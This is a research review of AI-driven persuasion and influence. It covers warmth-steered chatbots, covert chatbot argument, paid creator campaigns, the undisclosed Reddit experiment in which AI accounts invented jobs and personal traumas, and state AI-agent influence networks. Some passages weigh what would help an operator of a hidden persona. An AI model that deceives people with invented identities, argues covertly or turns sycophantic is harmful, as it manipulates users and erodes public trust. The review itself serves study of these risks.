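### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

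Apart from a 2024 field experiment that randomly assigned people creators to follow, researchers who study human influencers have mostly had to work with attachments that already existed. A chatbot makes it possible to create attachment in some people and not others. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with an openly available language model, Llama 3.1. They first found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to "relationship-seeking". They defined this as showing personality, humour and emotion, claiming lived experience, confiding things and taking an interest in the user. While the model was running, they changed its activity by this rule:

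new activity = original activity + λ × relationship-seeking direction

Kirk and colleagues made five versions of the model, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0 (the model's usual behavior), 0.5 and 1, running from cold and formal to very warm. They preferred this method to written instructions partly because users can override instructions during a conversation. When a simulated user asked the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models hardly changed.

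In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment also determined whether they discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. Participants knew throughout that they were talking to an AI. The table shows how much higher the two warm versions scored than the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

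| Outcome | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 |
| Likeable | 5.4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 |
| Made the user feel understood | 10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Reliance on the AI | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| More like a friend than a tool | 14.5 |

All of these differences except the one in helpfulness were statistically significant. Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less and grew less attached to it. The typical model released in 2025 corresponds to a λ of about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to that peak.

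In the first session, the warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the lead had fallen to 4 points, as people tired of the warm AI and gradually took to the cold one. But sadness at parting rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the warmer ones. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to the early stages of dependence, in which someone wants a thing more while enjoying it less.

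These findings, however, do not suggest widespread, strong attachment to the language model. The rise from the first week to the fourth was only about 2 points larger at λ = 0.5, the warmer setting, than at λ = −0.5. Most of the overall rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI. Participants also felt less understood over the month, whereas one would expect that feeling to deepen in a growing friendship.

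Kirk and colleagues also tried to measure attachment through behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave or spend unpaid time saying goodbye, and 44 percent said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people in a separate trial who had talked to the AI only once, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials. On average, warm versions got no more goodbyes than cold ones, because surprisingly many people said goodbye to the coldest version.

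Participants clearly noticed when the AI remembered them, but this had little effect on most measures of attachment. Even without memory, warm versions of the AI seemed considerably more personalised than cold ones. An operator may therefore be able to make Anna's followers feel that she knows them without keeping a file on each one.

### Whether the attachment persuaded anyone

The published trial doesn't show whether attachment to an AI makes people easier to persuade, although Kirk and colleagues collected data that could. Every week, participants discussed moral dilemmas with the AI and talked about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. Those assigned to policy topics rated their support for a policy before and after the AI argued in favour of it. Kirk and colleagues leave the results on influence for a separate paper. So far, the trial shows that a designer can produce some attachment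 within a month, but it provides little evidence of how much that attachment would help a persuader.

Two of the published results bear indirectly on the question. The reliance score includes a statement about having used the AI's information or acted on its advice that week. Warmth raised this score by 2.7 points, while talking about personal matters instead of policy raised it by 8.6. The personal content of the conversations seems to have mattered more than the AI's friendliness, which suggests that an operator would gain more from private messages about a follower's divorce than from friendly public posts. But the scores are self-reported, and personal conversations contain more advice that someone could act on within the same week.

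After a month with a warm version of the AI, participants also rated the chance that AI systems are really conscious, or have feelings, 4.9 points higher than those who had a cold version. A single conversation made no detectable difference. This looks like slow persuasion through manner alone, since nobody had asked the AI to argue for its own consciousness. However, people in the single-conversation trial answered a month later, while those in the month-long trial answered on their last day, so fading may explain some of the contrast. An AI that talks about its emotions is also giving a kind of testimony about whether AI has feelings, which it isn't doing on unrelated topics such as vaccines.

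Steering the model towards warmth made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37 percent at λ = −1.5 to 89 percent at λ = 1.5, settings somewhat beyond those in the trial. This is another problem for an operator who wants to befriend people and then change their minds, because a persona that always agrees with users won't persuade them of anything new. The operator could presumably instruct Anna to maintain her position on one subject, but would then have to find out how much she could disagree with users without damaging the friendship.

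### Existing companions and people looking on

Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 people who already had an AI companion, then asked 110 of them to talk once a week for four weeks to a generic chatbot with no particular character. At first, participants saw the new chatbot quite differently from their own companion. From the third week, their ratings of the two began to converge, and how they saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new one.

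If that carries over to covert personas, losing an account might set an operator back less, because followers who bonded with Anna could bond with her replacement within weeks. The evidence is thin. Everyone in the study had already chosen to use a companion, the study had no comparison group of people without one, and ratings may converge simply because people settle into their usual way of filling in a questionnaire. Hwang and colleagues measured perceptions and psychological effects but did not test whether the new chatbot could change anyone's opinion.

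They also point out that an AI companion can reply, unlike a television host. Anna is somewhere between the two. Most followers will only read her posts, but a few will write to her and get an answer, which others will see in the comments.

People may respond less favourably to a chatbot's companionship behaviours when they read a conversation than when they take part in it. For *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) generated 2,240 conversations between a simulated user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot behaved like a companion in some specific way, such as validating the user's feelings or claiming emotions of its own. They had 628 Americans, and then 3,646 people in four countries, rate the transcripts. Companionship behaviours made the chatbot less likeable and less trusted in both studies, with larger drops among women and older people. Kirk and colleagues' participants,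 who were in the conversation themselves, preferred moderate warmth to coldness.

Both findings may depend on people knowing that they are dealing with a machine. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the warmest version put people off because they don't expect emotional displays and claims of lived experience from something that isn't human. People accept these from other humans, so a covert persona, unlike an openly labelled companion, might be able to show as much warmth without putting people off, as long as they believe it is human. None of these experiments tested that.

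### Eight weeks of quiet argument

The closest thing to a test of slow influence is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and gave each person a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and people in one of them had one final conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

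The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for the one open conversation. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation was about ten times as effective by the first measure and twenty times by the second, so it is safer to say that the gap was very large than to quote either ratio. With three equal groups, the margin of error on the covert effect would be roughly ±0.09 SD before any adjustment for people's earlier answers. The true covert effect could be zero or as much as a third of the open conversation's effect, but hardly more.

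This counts against the idea that an AI can shift people's politics by including opinions in everyday conversations, though the main obstacle may be that the subject seldom comes up. As a hypothetical example, suppose that only one user in ten mentioned the policy, and that the chatbot moved each of those users by 0.34 SD. The average over all users would be 0.034 SD, exactly what Velez and colleagues found, even though the chatbot was almost as persuasive as the open one when the policy came up. The result therefore doesn't measure how much covert argument affects someone who hears it. Velez and colleagues also argue that because chatbots can't force users into a political argument, experiments that assign people to have one probably overstate the danger.

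A small experiment supports the view that secrecy isn't the obstacle to persuasion. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement and four with one that was not. Participants were unaware of the intent, but their judgements moved substantially in the intended direction and had moved further two weeks later. Everyone received the argument because the conversation was about the scenario from the start. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable, so greater liking for the persuader can't easily explain the shift. The size of the shift isn't comparable with the 0.034 or 0.36 SD effects, because the sample was small and the effects were calculated from changes within the same person. The growth over time is unusual enough that the experiment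 needs repeating.

The timing in the larger experiment also favoured the open conversation, which came at the end, when its effect was fresh. Most of the effect of the AI conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues tested had faded within months. An open argument can also be much denser with claims than a remark dropped into a request for a recipe.

Unlike this chatbot, a persona lets its operator choose the subject. Anna's operator can bring up the vaccine every Tuesday without waiting for anyone to ask, which avoids the problem that probably limited the covert chatbot. But her followers get only one or two sentences and can scroll past them, whereas a user who asks a chatbot about trade policy wants to read the answer.

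Velez and colleagues randomised what the chatbot argued, but not how attached people were to it. Some users may have grown a little fond of it over the eight weeks, since sadness at parting rose even for the cold versions in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. But a chatbot that people use for their own errands is very different from a nurse whose life they have followed since January, and the experiment can't show what that kind of bond would add. If attachment simply multiplied the covert effect, it would have to do so more than tenfold to match one open conversation, and nothing in the research on influencers suggests a multiplier of that size for opinions. Attachment could more plausibly work by keeping people reading, so that a follower who would have ignored one remark about the vaccine from a stranger reads thirty from Anna.

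## Field data on influencer campaigns

Reading thirty posts on one issue from a familiar account is close to how many young Americans already follow the news. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a late-2024 Pew Research Center report in which 37 percent of adults under 30, and 26 percent of those aged 30 to 49, regularly got news from creators. Creators build a following by posting original content on social media. Pew also found that 77 percent of high-profile news influencers had never worked in the news industry. CU Boulder's *TikTok doesn’t change minds—it changes moods* (2026) cites Pew's finding that about one in five American adults regularly gets news from TikTok, though some of that news presumably comes from newspapers and broadcasters with accounts there.

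Political campaigns use online creators to reach the audiences who follow them. The Democratic Party invited more than 200 creators to its 2024 convention, and both parties' teams sponsored creators' content. The Federal Election Commission doesn't require campaigns to disclose these payments, so there is no reliable total. State and local governments in Colorado, Oklahoma and Minneapolis have enlisted creators with small followings to promote vaccines or counter misinformation. Chmel and colleagues measured how a paid programme of this kind affected people's opinions.

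### Five new creators for five months

The Better Internet Initiative (BII) pays creators to make about ten fact-checked videos each over a year, on climate change, democracy, the economy or public health. Most of them normally post about things like food, fashion or celebrities. They choose their topics from BII's list and make the videos in their own voice, alongside their usual material. The videos take liberal positions but don't support a party. This is close to the plan for Anna, except that the creators are real.

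In August 2024, Chmel and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and randomly divided them into five groups. An algorithm chose five of the 20 creators of the relevant type to suit each participant's interests.

| Group | What participants received | Political share of the creators' videos |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly apolitical creators | Five lifestyle or entertainment creators paid by BII | 20% |
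| Mostly political creators | Five creators who comment on the news from the left, some of them paid by BII | 77% |
| Non-political creators | Five creators of comedy, food, travel and similar videos | 10% |
| Text only | BII's main points in five bullets, by email and text message every two weeks | – |
| Control | Nothing | – |

Some participants in the three creator groups got only the recommendations, and others got a dollar for each creator they followed. A third set, about 360 people per group, could take nine quizzes between August and December. Each quiz paid $20 in credits for answering at least four of five questions about the creators' videos. None of the questions were about politics, so that the quizzes wouldn't teach participants anything about it.

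The quizzes worked well at getting people to watch. Participants who could take them reported watching 11 to 15 videos from each creator. The YouTube histories that some of them shared showed 6 to 8 per creator on that platform alone. They watched 9.5 times as much in weeks when a quiz was open, so much of the viewing was study for the quizzes. Recommendations and one-dollar payments had about 30 percent of the quizzes' effect on reported viewing. The results below all come from the quiz groups.

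Two of the paper's five authors came from BII. They contributed to the design and the interpretation but had no access to the data.

### Small changes in opinion, larger ones in giving

Chmel and colleagues surveyed participants shortly before the November election and again in January. The table shows how much more liberal the two groups with progressive creators were than each comparison group, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5 percent level. Most of these tests were one-sided, meaning they tested only for a shift in the predicted direction, so a smaller difference could count as significant.

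| | Against control | Against non-political creators | Against text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy attitudes before the election** | | | |
| Mostly apolitical creators | 0.05 | 0.15* | 0.05 |
| Mostly political creators | 0.03 | 0.12* | 0.02 |
| **Policy attitudes in January** | | | |
| Mostly apolitical creators | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Mostly political creators | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| **Donation choices in January** | | | |
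| Mostly apolitical creators | 0.21* | 0.19* | 0.13* |
| Mostly political creators | 0.15* | 0.13* | 0.08 |

The headline effect on policy attitudes, a little over 0.1 SD before the election, was measured against people who followed non-political creators. It would be about 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale with an SD of 25. Compared with the control group, the effect was half that size or less and could easily be due to chance. The two comparisons differ because the non-political group moved about 0.1 SD to the right.

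Chmel and colleagues suggest that the non-political group drifted to the right because its members spent more time on social media during a campaign, when the content there was more conservative than they were or conservative content was more persuasive. If so, this group is the right comparison, because its members had the same encouragement to go online, and the progressive creators offset that drift. But the drift was only borderline significant. If it was partly chance, the progressive creators' true effect on policy attitudes is closer to the 0.03 or 0.05 SD in the first column.

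The results on giving are more robust. In January, participants divided $100 of the researchers' money among up to two of ten organisations, knowing that the researchers would carry out 50 randomly chosen decisions. In the control group, 61 percent gave to at least one liberal cause, such as Planned Parenthood. The share was 13 points higher among followers of mostly apolitical creators and 8 points higher among followers of mostly political ones, or roughly 10 points higher overall. It was also 6 points higher among people who had followed creators of comedy and travel videos. Compared with that group, the share was 7 points higher for the mostly apolitical creators and 3 points higher for the mostly political ones, and the 3-point difference could be chance.

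After a correction for 94 comparisons, the effects on donations and political knowledge had the strongest support. The evidence for changes in attitudes was weaker, and the estimated risk that such a finding was a false positive was as high as 30 percent. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, since 73 percent thought the study was partly about creators' influence on political attitudes. Chmel and colleagues reply that followers of mostly apolitical creators didn't notice their feeds becoming more political. They add that the effects were about the same among people who had wrongly claimed to have voted, who are presumably more likely than most to give socially acceptable answers.

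Knowledge rose roughly in line with the amount of political content. Compared with the control group, the share of correct answers to three questions about current politics before the election was 19 percentage points higher for mostly political creators, 10 points higher for mostly apolitical ones and 5 points higher for non-political ones. This fits Merz's conclusion that what people learn from an influencer depends mainly on the content.

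Followers of mostly political creators also became more favourable to the Democrats. They were 6 points more likely than followers of non-political creators to report voting for Kamala Harris, and about 3 points more likely than the control group. Chmel and colleagues treat this result cautiously because they found no such effect on House and Senate votes.

None of the creators detectably changed registration, turnout or protest attendance, and Chmel and colleagues could rule out an increase in overall participation of more than about 0.1 standard deviations. Turnout in 2024 was very high, which left fewer people to mobilise. Still, a single text from a friend appears to have raised turnout by about 8 percentage points in 2018, while five months of videos from likeable strangers had no comparable effect.

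Chmel and colleagues argue that these effects are large by the standards of American campaigns. In 2020, for example, about 140 mostly friendly political advertisements on Facebook or Instagram hardly changed anyone's attitudes. But participants in the quiz groups won the $20 bonus 63 percent of the time, earning about $113 each over the nine quizzes, which is more than any campaign can pay voters to watch.

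### Did trust do the work?

The mostly apolitical creators changed policy attitudes about as much as the mostly political ones, while posting much less about politics. Chmel and colleagues attribute the mostly apolitical creators' influence to credibility and the others' to the quantity of their political posts. In January, participants rated the mostly apolitical creators 0.29 points higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale (about 0.37 SD).

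The argument depends on a calculation of persuasion per political video. Participants watched roughly 60 videos from their five creators. If 20 percent of the videos were political in the group with mostly apolitical creators and 77 percent in the group with mostly political ones, participants watched about 12 and 46 political videos respectively. The pre-election effects of 0.15 and 0.12 SD then work out to about 0.013 and 0.003 SD per political video, so the mostly apolitical creators look nearly five times as persuasive by this measure.

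The per-video calculation assumes that the forty-sixth video persuades as well as the first. Suppose instead that ten videos are enough to persuade people of everything they will accept about the price of medicines. Both groups would then change by the same amount, and the creators who posted less would look several times as persuasive per video even if participants trusted all the creators equally. The calculation also assumes that participants watched the same mix of videos that the creators posted, but they could have skipped the political ones because the quizzes didn't cover them.

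The two types of creator also said different things. BII's staff reviewed the videos they paid for and kept them factual and non-partisan, whereas 30 percent of the mostly political creators' videos criticised the Republican Party, compared with 1 percent of the mostly apolitical creators'. Viewers may have trusted the mostly apolitical creators more because they rarely attacked anyone. If so, the trust would come partly from the message. The experiment changed the speaker and the content together, so it can't separate their effects.

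Attachment doesn't explain the difference either. Participants felt almost equally connected to the two types of creator, with a gap of 0.06 points and a margin of error of about ±0.24. Both averaged about 2.8 out of 5 in January. At the start of the study, participants had given the accounts they already followed an average of 2.76. If these ratings are comparable, people can come to feel as close to a stranger within five months as they do to a typical account they chose to follow, which would help Anna's operator. The ratings may also mean that people don't feel very close to most of the accounts they follow.

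Chmel and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing participants' ratings of their creators, and found larger effects among people who considered their creators trustworthy, interesting and informative, and who felt connected to them. But participants gave these ratings after months of watching, so persuasion may have raised the ratings, as in the experiments by Merz and von Sikorski. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with ratings predicted from participants' characteristics at the start of the study, and got similar but less precise results. This rules out higher ratings caused by persuasion as the explanation, but people who trust creators may still be easier to persuade in general, as may also be true of people who trust AI.

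The researchers also found no detectable differences in persuasiveness between creators of the same type, though one might expect large differences if the messenger mattered a great deal. With 20 creators per type and five per participant, however, each creator had only about 90 viewers in the quiz group on average, too few to detect any but large differences. Hasell and Chinn (2025), in *Influence You Can Trust?*, note that followers often see influencers as credible experts who resemble them, but that relatively little research in the United States has examined trust in influencers on politics specifically.

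A better test would give the same script to creators whom participants trust to different degrees. Another would randomly vary what a creator's existing followers see. Chmel and colleagues considered the second design, but it requires many creators who will change their content on request and a way to find and survey their followers. They also mention Kim and York's study of Instagram influencers who suddenly became political after the Israel–Hamas conflict began. Loyal followers, identified by their frequent comments, disengaged from these influencers. Anna's followers may likewise leave when she brings up the vaccine after eight months of dog pictures.

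### The message without the messenger

The text-only group received a summary of the issues from which BII's creators had chosen their topics. No creator appeared in it, so of all the groups in the experiment, this one came closest to receiving the creators' message on its own.

The creators had no clear advantage over the text messages in changing policy attitudes. The messages also increased agreement with broader claims, such as that the government needs to restrain the power of markets, about as much as the videos did. The clearest difference was in giving to a liberal cause. Text messages raised the share who gave by 5 percentage points, and mostly apolitical creators raised it by 13. The 8-point difference may come from having a person deliver the message, but it could have other causes.

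However, the groups differed in at least three ways besides the messenger. First, the creators used video, with faces, voices and jokes, and a video of an unknown actor might have worked equally well. Second, the content differed in wording and amount. Twelve political videos of typical length for these creators total about 11 minutes, while the text group received a few dozen bullet points over the whole period. Third, participants had a reason to concentrate on the videos because they would later take a quiz worth $20. Nobody paid the text group to read anything, and its members could delete every message unopened and still remain in the group.

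All of this probably helped the creators, so 8 points is more likely to overstate the source effect than understate it. A group that took paid quizzes on the text messages would have controlled for differences in attention. Another group could have watched an unknown narrator read the creators' scripts.

Outside an experiment, creators also offer a campaign their audience's attention. People who delete a political newsletter will open a favourite cook's video without being paid to. This can give a creator considerable influence even if the source effect is zero. The experiment provides some evidence that creators can hold an audience, since participants still watched several videos a week from the creators the researchers had picked for them in the month after the last quiz.

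### A TikTok experiment that found no change in attitudes

*What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2026) reports a field experiment with students at a large American public university. Watching political influencers on TikTok left the students with more negative emotions, which CU Boulder lists as sadness, anger and anxiety, but seemingly had no effect on their political attitudes.

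The obvious explanation for the difference from Chmel and colleagues' results is that familiarity and trust may not have had time to develop in the TikTok study. Chmel and colleagues describe that study as a month long, while CU Boulder describes it as a week long, and either is much shorter than August to December.

Sample size also matters, because a simple comparison needs nearly 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD. Researchers need fewer if they adjust for participants' earlier answers, as Chmel and colleagues did, but an experiment at a single university could easily miss an effect of this size. A null result from such an experiment probably rules out only a large effect.

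The two studies may not disagree. The mostly political group is the closest match to political influencers on TikTok, and its policy attitudes before the election differed from the control group's by only 0.03 SD. The larger difference, 0.12 SD, appears only in comparison with people who had drifted to the right while watching non-political creators. If Chmel and colleagues had included only the mostly political creators and a control group, they too would have reported no detectable change in policy attitudes before the election, but they would still have found the effects on knowledge and donations.

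The change in mood could matter in its own right, because an operator who wants people to give up on politics or dislike the other side may not need to change their opinions about policy. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 people, in which researchers gave users of Twitter, now X, an incentive to unfollow hyperpartisan influencers. Their feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5 percent compared with the control group, and the improvement lasted at least six months. The percentage is relative, so if the control group's average warmth were 20 out of 100, the gain would be about 5 points.

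These participants had chosen the influencers themselves, so the experiments complement those that used assigned strangers. The effect also lasted surprisingly long, given that most of the effect of a conversation with an AI had gone within 5 to 10 months. One possible reason is that someone who unfollows an angry account continues to avoid its posts, while someone who talks to a chatbot once hears plenty of other arguments afterward. But unfollowing an influencer removes both the speaker and the posts, so these experiments don't show whether the same posts from a stranger would have caused as much hostility.

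### Likes, sales and invented influencers

Marketing researchers have studied influencers far more than political scientists have. Chmel and colleagues cite work by Leung and colleagues and a meta-analysis by Barari, Eisend and Jain as examples of a large literature on consumer engagement and purchases.

Those outcomes don't translate easily into political persuasion. Engagement means likes, comments and shares, and people share things for many reasons besides believing them, as the Indonesian celebrity experiment suggested. An intention to buy is a survey answer, usually about a product the participant risks nothing by approving of. Sales are actual behaviour, but a fan who buys a lipstick may have already wanted one and only needed a brand to choose. Someone who already has a political opinion is in a different position, and in the older experiments on source credibility, the speaker made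 less difference to such people.

Virtual influencers have shown that an invented person can attract an audience and advertisers. *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) traces the format to Miquela, a computer-generated character who began posting on Instagram in April 2016 with no explanation of what she was. In 2018 it emerged that Brud, a Los Angeles start-up, had made her, and in 2019 she appeared in a Calvin Klein advertisement with the model Bella Hadid. 3D artists had to produce each image of the early characters. Since 2023, operators have increasingly used generative models, which can keep a face consistent across hundreds of posts.

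Aitana López, a persona run by a Barcelona agency, reportedly earned up to $11,000 in a month. Other outlets have given figures from €4,000 to about $17,000, but all of them come from the agency and nobody has audited them. Even if they are accurate, they measure what advertisers and subscribers will pay. Advertisers may be buying reach, novelty or a model who is always available, none of which requires anyone to trust Aitana's product recommendations.

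To find out whether virtual influencers persuade as well as human ones, researchers would need to show people the same endorsement from each. Comparing a real woman with an openly virtual one changes both the quality of the performance and what the audience knows about it, so the study would also need a third group that sees the virtual woman and believes she is real. The difference in persuasion between that group and the one watching the real woman would show how well software can imitate a person. The difference between the two virtual groups would show how much knowing she is virtual reduces her persuasiveness. Anna's operator depends on the first difference being small, and has a reason to hide that she is virtual only if the second is large.

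## AI-operated personas observed in use

In November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich began posting AI-written comments on Reddit without telling users. Many of the comments included made-up claims about the commenter's job or experiences. Governments and companies have since run covert personas on a larger scale, but the Zurich experiment is unusual because it recorded how often readers said they had reconsidered their views.

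### Undisclosed accounts on r/ChangeMyView

The researchers, whose names are not public, chose r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million users where people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a reply that convinces them to reconsider. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply, according to their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The table shows how often each kind earned a delta, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

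| Kind of reply | What the AI had to work with | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% (12 to 23) |
| Personalised | The post, plus the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from their earlier posts | 18% (13 to 25) |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a model further trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% (5 to 14) |
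| Human comments, for comparison | – | 3% (2 to 3) |

For each post, the AI wrote 16 replies, another model picked the most promising one, and a researcher read it before it went online. Personalisation added 1 point, which could easily be due to chance but is consistent with the small gains that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The community-aligned replies did about half as well as the others, although they should have sounded most like the forum's regulars. But they came from a single model, while the other two kinds drew on three, so the local style may not be the cause.

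The AI's large lead over human commenters remains even after allowing for deleted posts. The researchers excluded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. If people tend to delete a post when nobody has convinced them, this exclusion inflates the AI's success rate. In the worst case, where none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the generic and personalised rates would be about 8 percent and the community-aligned rate about 4 percent, still above the human rate.

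The 3 percent also includes every careless comment on the forum, so it is easy to beat. The researchers therefore compared the AI with individual users. They defined experts as frequent commenters with at least 30 earlier deltas. The generic replies had a higher success rate than about 96 percent of these experts, and the personalised replies had a higher rate than about 98 percent.

A delta doesn't always mark a full change of mind, though. In one of the researchers' examples, someone who wanted higher pay for teachers of shortage subjects gave a delta to a commenter for raising points the poster had ignored, but didn't say they had dropped the idea. People who post there have also asked for counterarguments, unlike most people scrolling through a feed. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI earned roughly 70 deltas on the posts that counted, and the summary mentions no later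 check on whether the people who gave them still held their new views.

### The objections and the withdrawal

NPR's *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI* (2025) reports that the researchers had no permission from the people their AI talked to, who had agreed only to argue with strangers. The university's ethics committee had approved the study. The researchers told the forum's moderators about it on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April.

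Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, list the community's complaints. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed automation, the AI had guessed people's ethnicity and politics without asking, and it had claimed a profession or a personal trauma in some comments. Users also raised a fair scientific objection by asking how the researchers knew that their AI had been arguing with people and not with someone else's bots.

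Reddit called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment" (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*) and banned the accounts. The study's leader received a formal warning. The full paper is no longer available, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes the study as abandoned. The success rates therefore come from a short summary of a study that was never peer-reviewed.

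### Jobs and experiences that nobody had

Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI's comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts. They had a language model label each comment, then checked 100 of its identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors.

| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Claimed an identity for the writer | 42.9% |
| Referred to the poster's identity | 46.1% |
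| Appealed to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Cited an outside source, such as a law or a report | 74.8% |
| Claimed credentials, such as a degree or training | 3.9% |

In one comment, the AI accused a poster of wanting an intellectual aristocracy. It then claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who could explain social issues better than most political analysts. Readers can't check these claims, just as they can't check Anna's night on the ward. Credentials are easier to question, since someone may ask where the writer trained. That might be why so few comments claimed credentials, but the models may also have learned to write this way from Reddit.

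Jaidka and Ahmed compare these figures with two earlier studies of human comments on the same forum. Most human counterarguments made no appeal to authority. Those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources, while the AI relied more on outside sources. So appeals to experience are normal on the forum, and the AI's comments stand out because nearly all contained an appeal to authority and many combined several kinds.

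The comparison is rough because the human comments came from different threads. The AI's comments were also fairly long, with a median of 226 words, so they had room for both a law and an anecdote. A language model chose each one from 16 candidates, so the frequency of invented experience may partly reflect how that model chose.

### Did the invented identities persuade anyone?

These two results don't show that the AI won because it pretended to be people with relevant experience. The experiment randomised what the AI knew about the poster and how its developers had trained it, but not whether it claimed an identity. Jaidka and Ahmed counted identity claims but couldn't match comments to the three conditions, and they didn't test whether comments with such claims earned more deltas.

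Even a clear correlation between identity claims and deltas would be hard to interpret. If the AI invented experiences mostly in threads about personal matters such as divorce, and posters in those threads award deltas more readily to anyone, then comments with invented experiences would earn more deltas even if the inventions made no difference. The AI's comments also cited many outside sources, and the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that dense factual claims can persuade without a claimed identity.

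A clean test would randomly add or omit a line such as "I work in tech" while keeping the argument the same. If the line raised the success rate from 12 to 17 percent, researchers would need about 770 posts in each group, or about 1,540 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The archive contains slightly fewer threads than that. An experiment of this size would therefore have had to test nothing else to answer the question, and it would still have missed a smaller effect.

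Such a test would also cover only personas that users barely get to know. The accounts posted about 46 comments each, almost always in a new thread, so few posters on r/ChangeMyView can have met the same one twice, and none had eight months to grow attached to it.

### Campaigns run by AI agents

In September 2026, The New York Times reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents on social media (Frenkel, Tan and Volz 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). Agents are programs that can operate software and complete tasks on their own. According to unnamed American officials, hundreds of agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts and coordinated their messages. The officials described the campaigns as crude, but said they were among the first in which agents built on freely available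 Chinese models had handled every stage.

*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the article, reports that the Chinese and Iranian campaigns had state backing and that investigators traced two Israeli ones to private companies. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, posted memes and criticism of the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed them.

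Meta had removed what looks like the same network some weeks earlier. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran, posing as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Atlanta and San Diego. It reports an Instagram audience of about 79,400. But according to the report, only some of the content was AI-generated, and its account of this network doesn't mention agents. If the two reports describe the same network, it is unclear how much of the work AI did. The officials may know things that Meta left out, or the newspaper's general description may not fit every campaign equally well.

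It is also unclear whether the personas or the memes attracted the 79,400 followers. Meta says the operators used the invented Americans to manage meme accounts. Someone who follows a page for its jokes about politicians may never notice that its supposed owner is a graphic designer from Atlanta. In that case, the persona mainly made the page look American-owned to anyone who checked, which could help the operators without making the memes more persuasive.

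The figure works out to about 2,600 followers per Instagram account, if few people followed more than one. Emily Hart had several times that many after a month, according to her creator.

### An Israeli company's explanation

One of the Israeli campaigns belonged to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. An American security official told the newspaper that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts, which joined discussions of Israel's coming election. Some of their posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him.

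IntelEye says it was running a safety experiment. The Jerusalem Post (2026) quotes its co-founder Maor Sellek as saying that the company "does not operate influence campaigns" and was studying how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, to better detect such misuse. He said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked, and their comments did little to raise engagement.

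Posts on both sides of the election fit this explanation, since a campaign for Netanyahu would be very unlikely to attack him. They would also make sense if the company wanted to show potential customers what it could do, or if it only cared about getting reactions. If it was an experiment, its subjects were voters who hadn't agreed to take part, like the posters on r/ChangeMyView. A reader who argued with one of these accounts would have had the same experience whatever the company's motive.

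### Elaborate personas with small audiences

Meta's report covers several other networks that the company removed. All of them used some generative AI, but their operators put very different amounts of work into their invented people.

| Network | Invented identities | Instagram followers |
|---|---|---|
| Russian, aimed mainly at France | Analysts, journalists and former officials, with AI-generated faces and videos of the same people talking | 200 |
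| Iranian, aimed at several African countries | Researchers, nurses and women's rights advocates, with photographs of local people | 4,200 |
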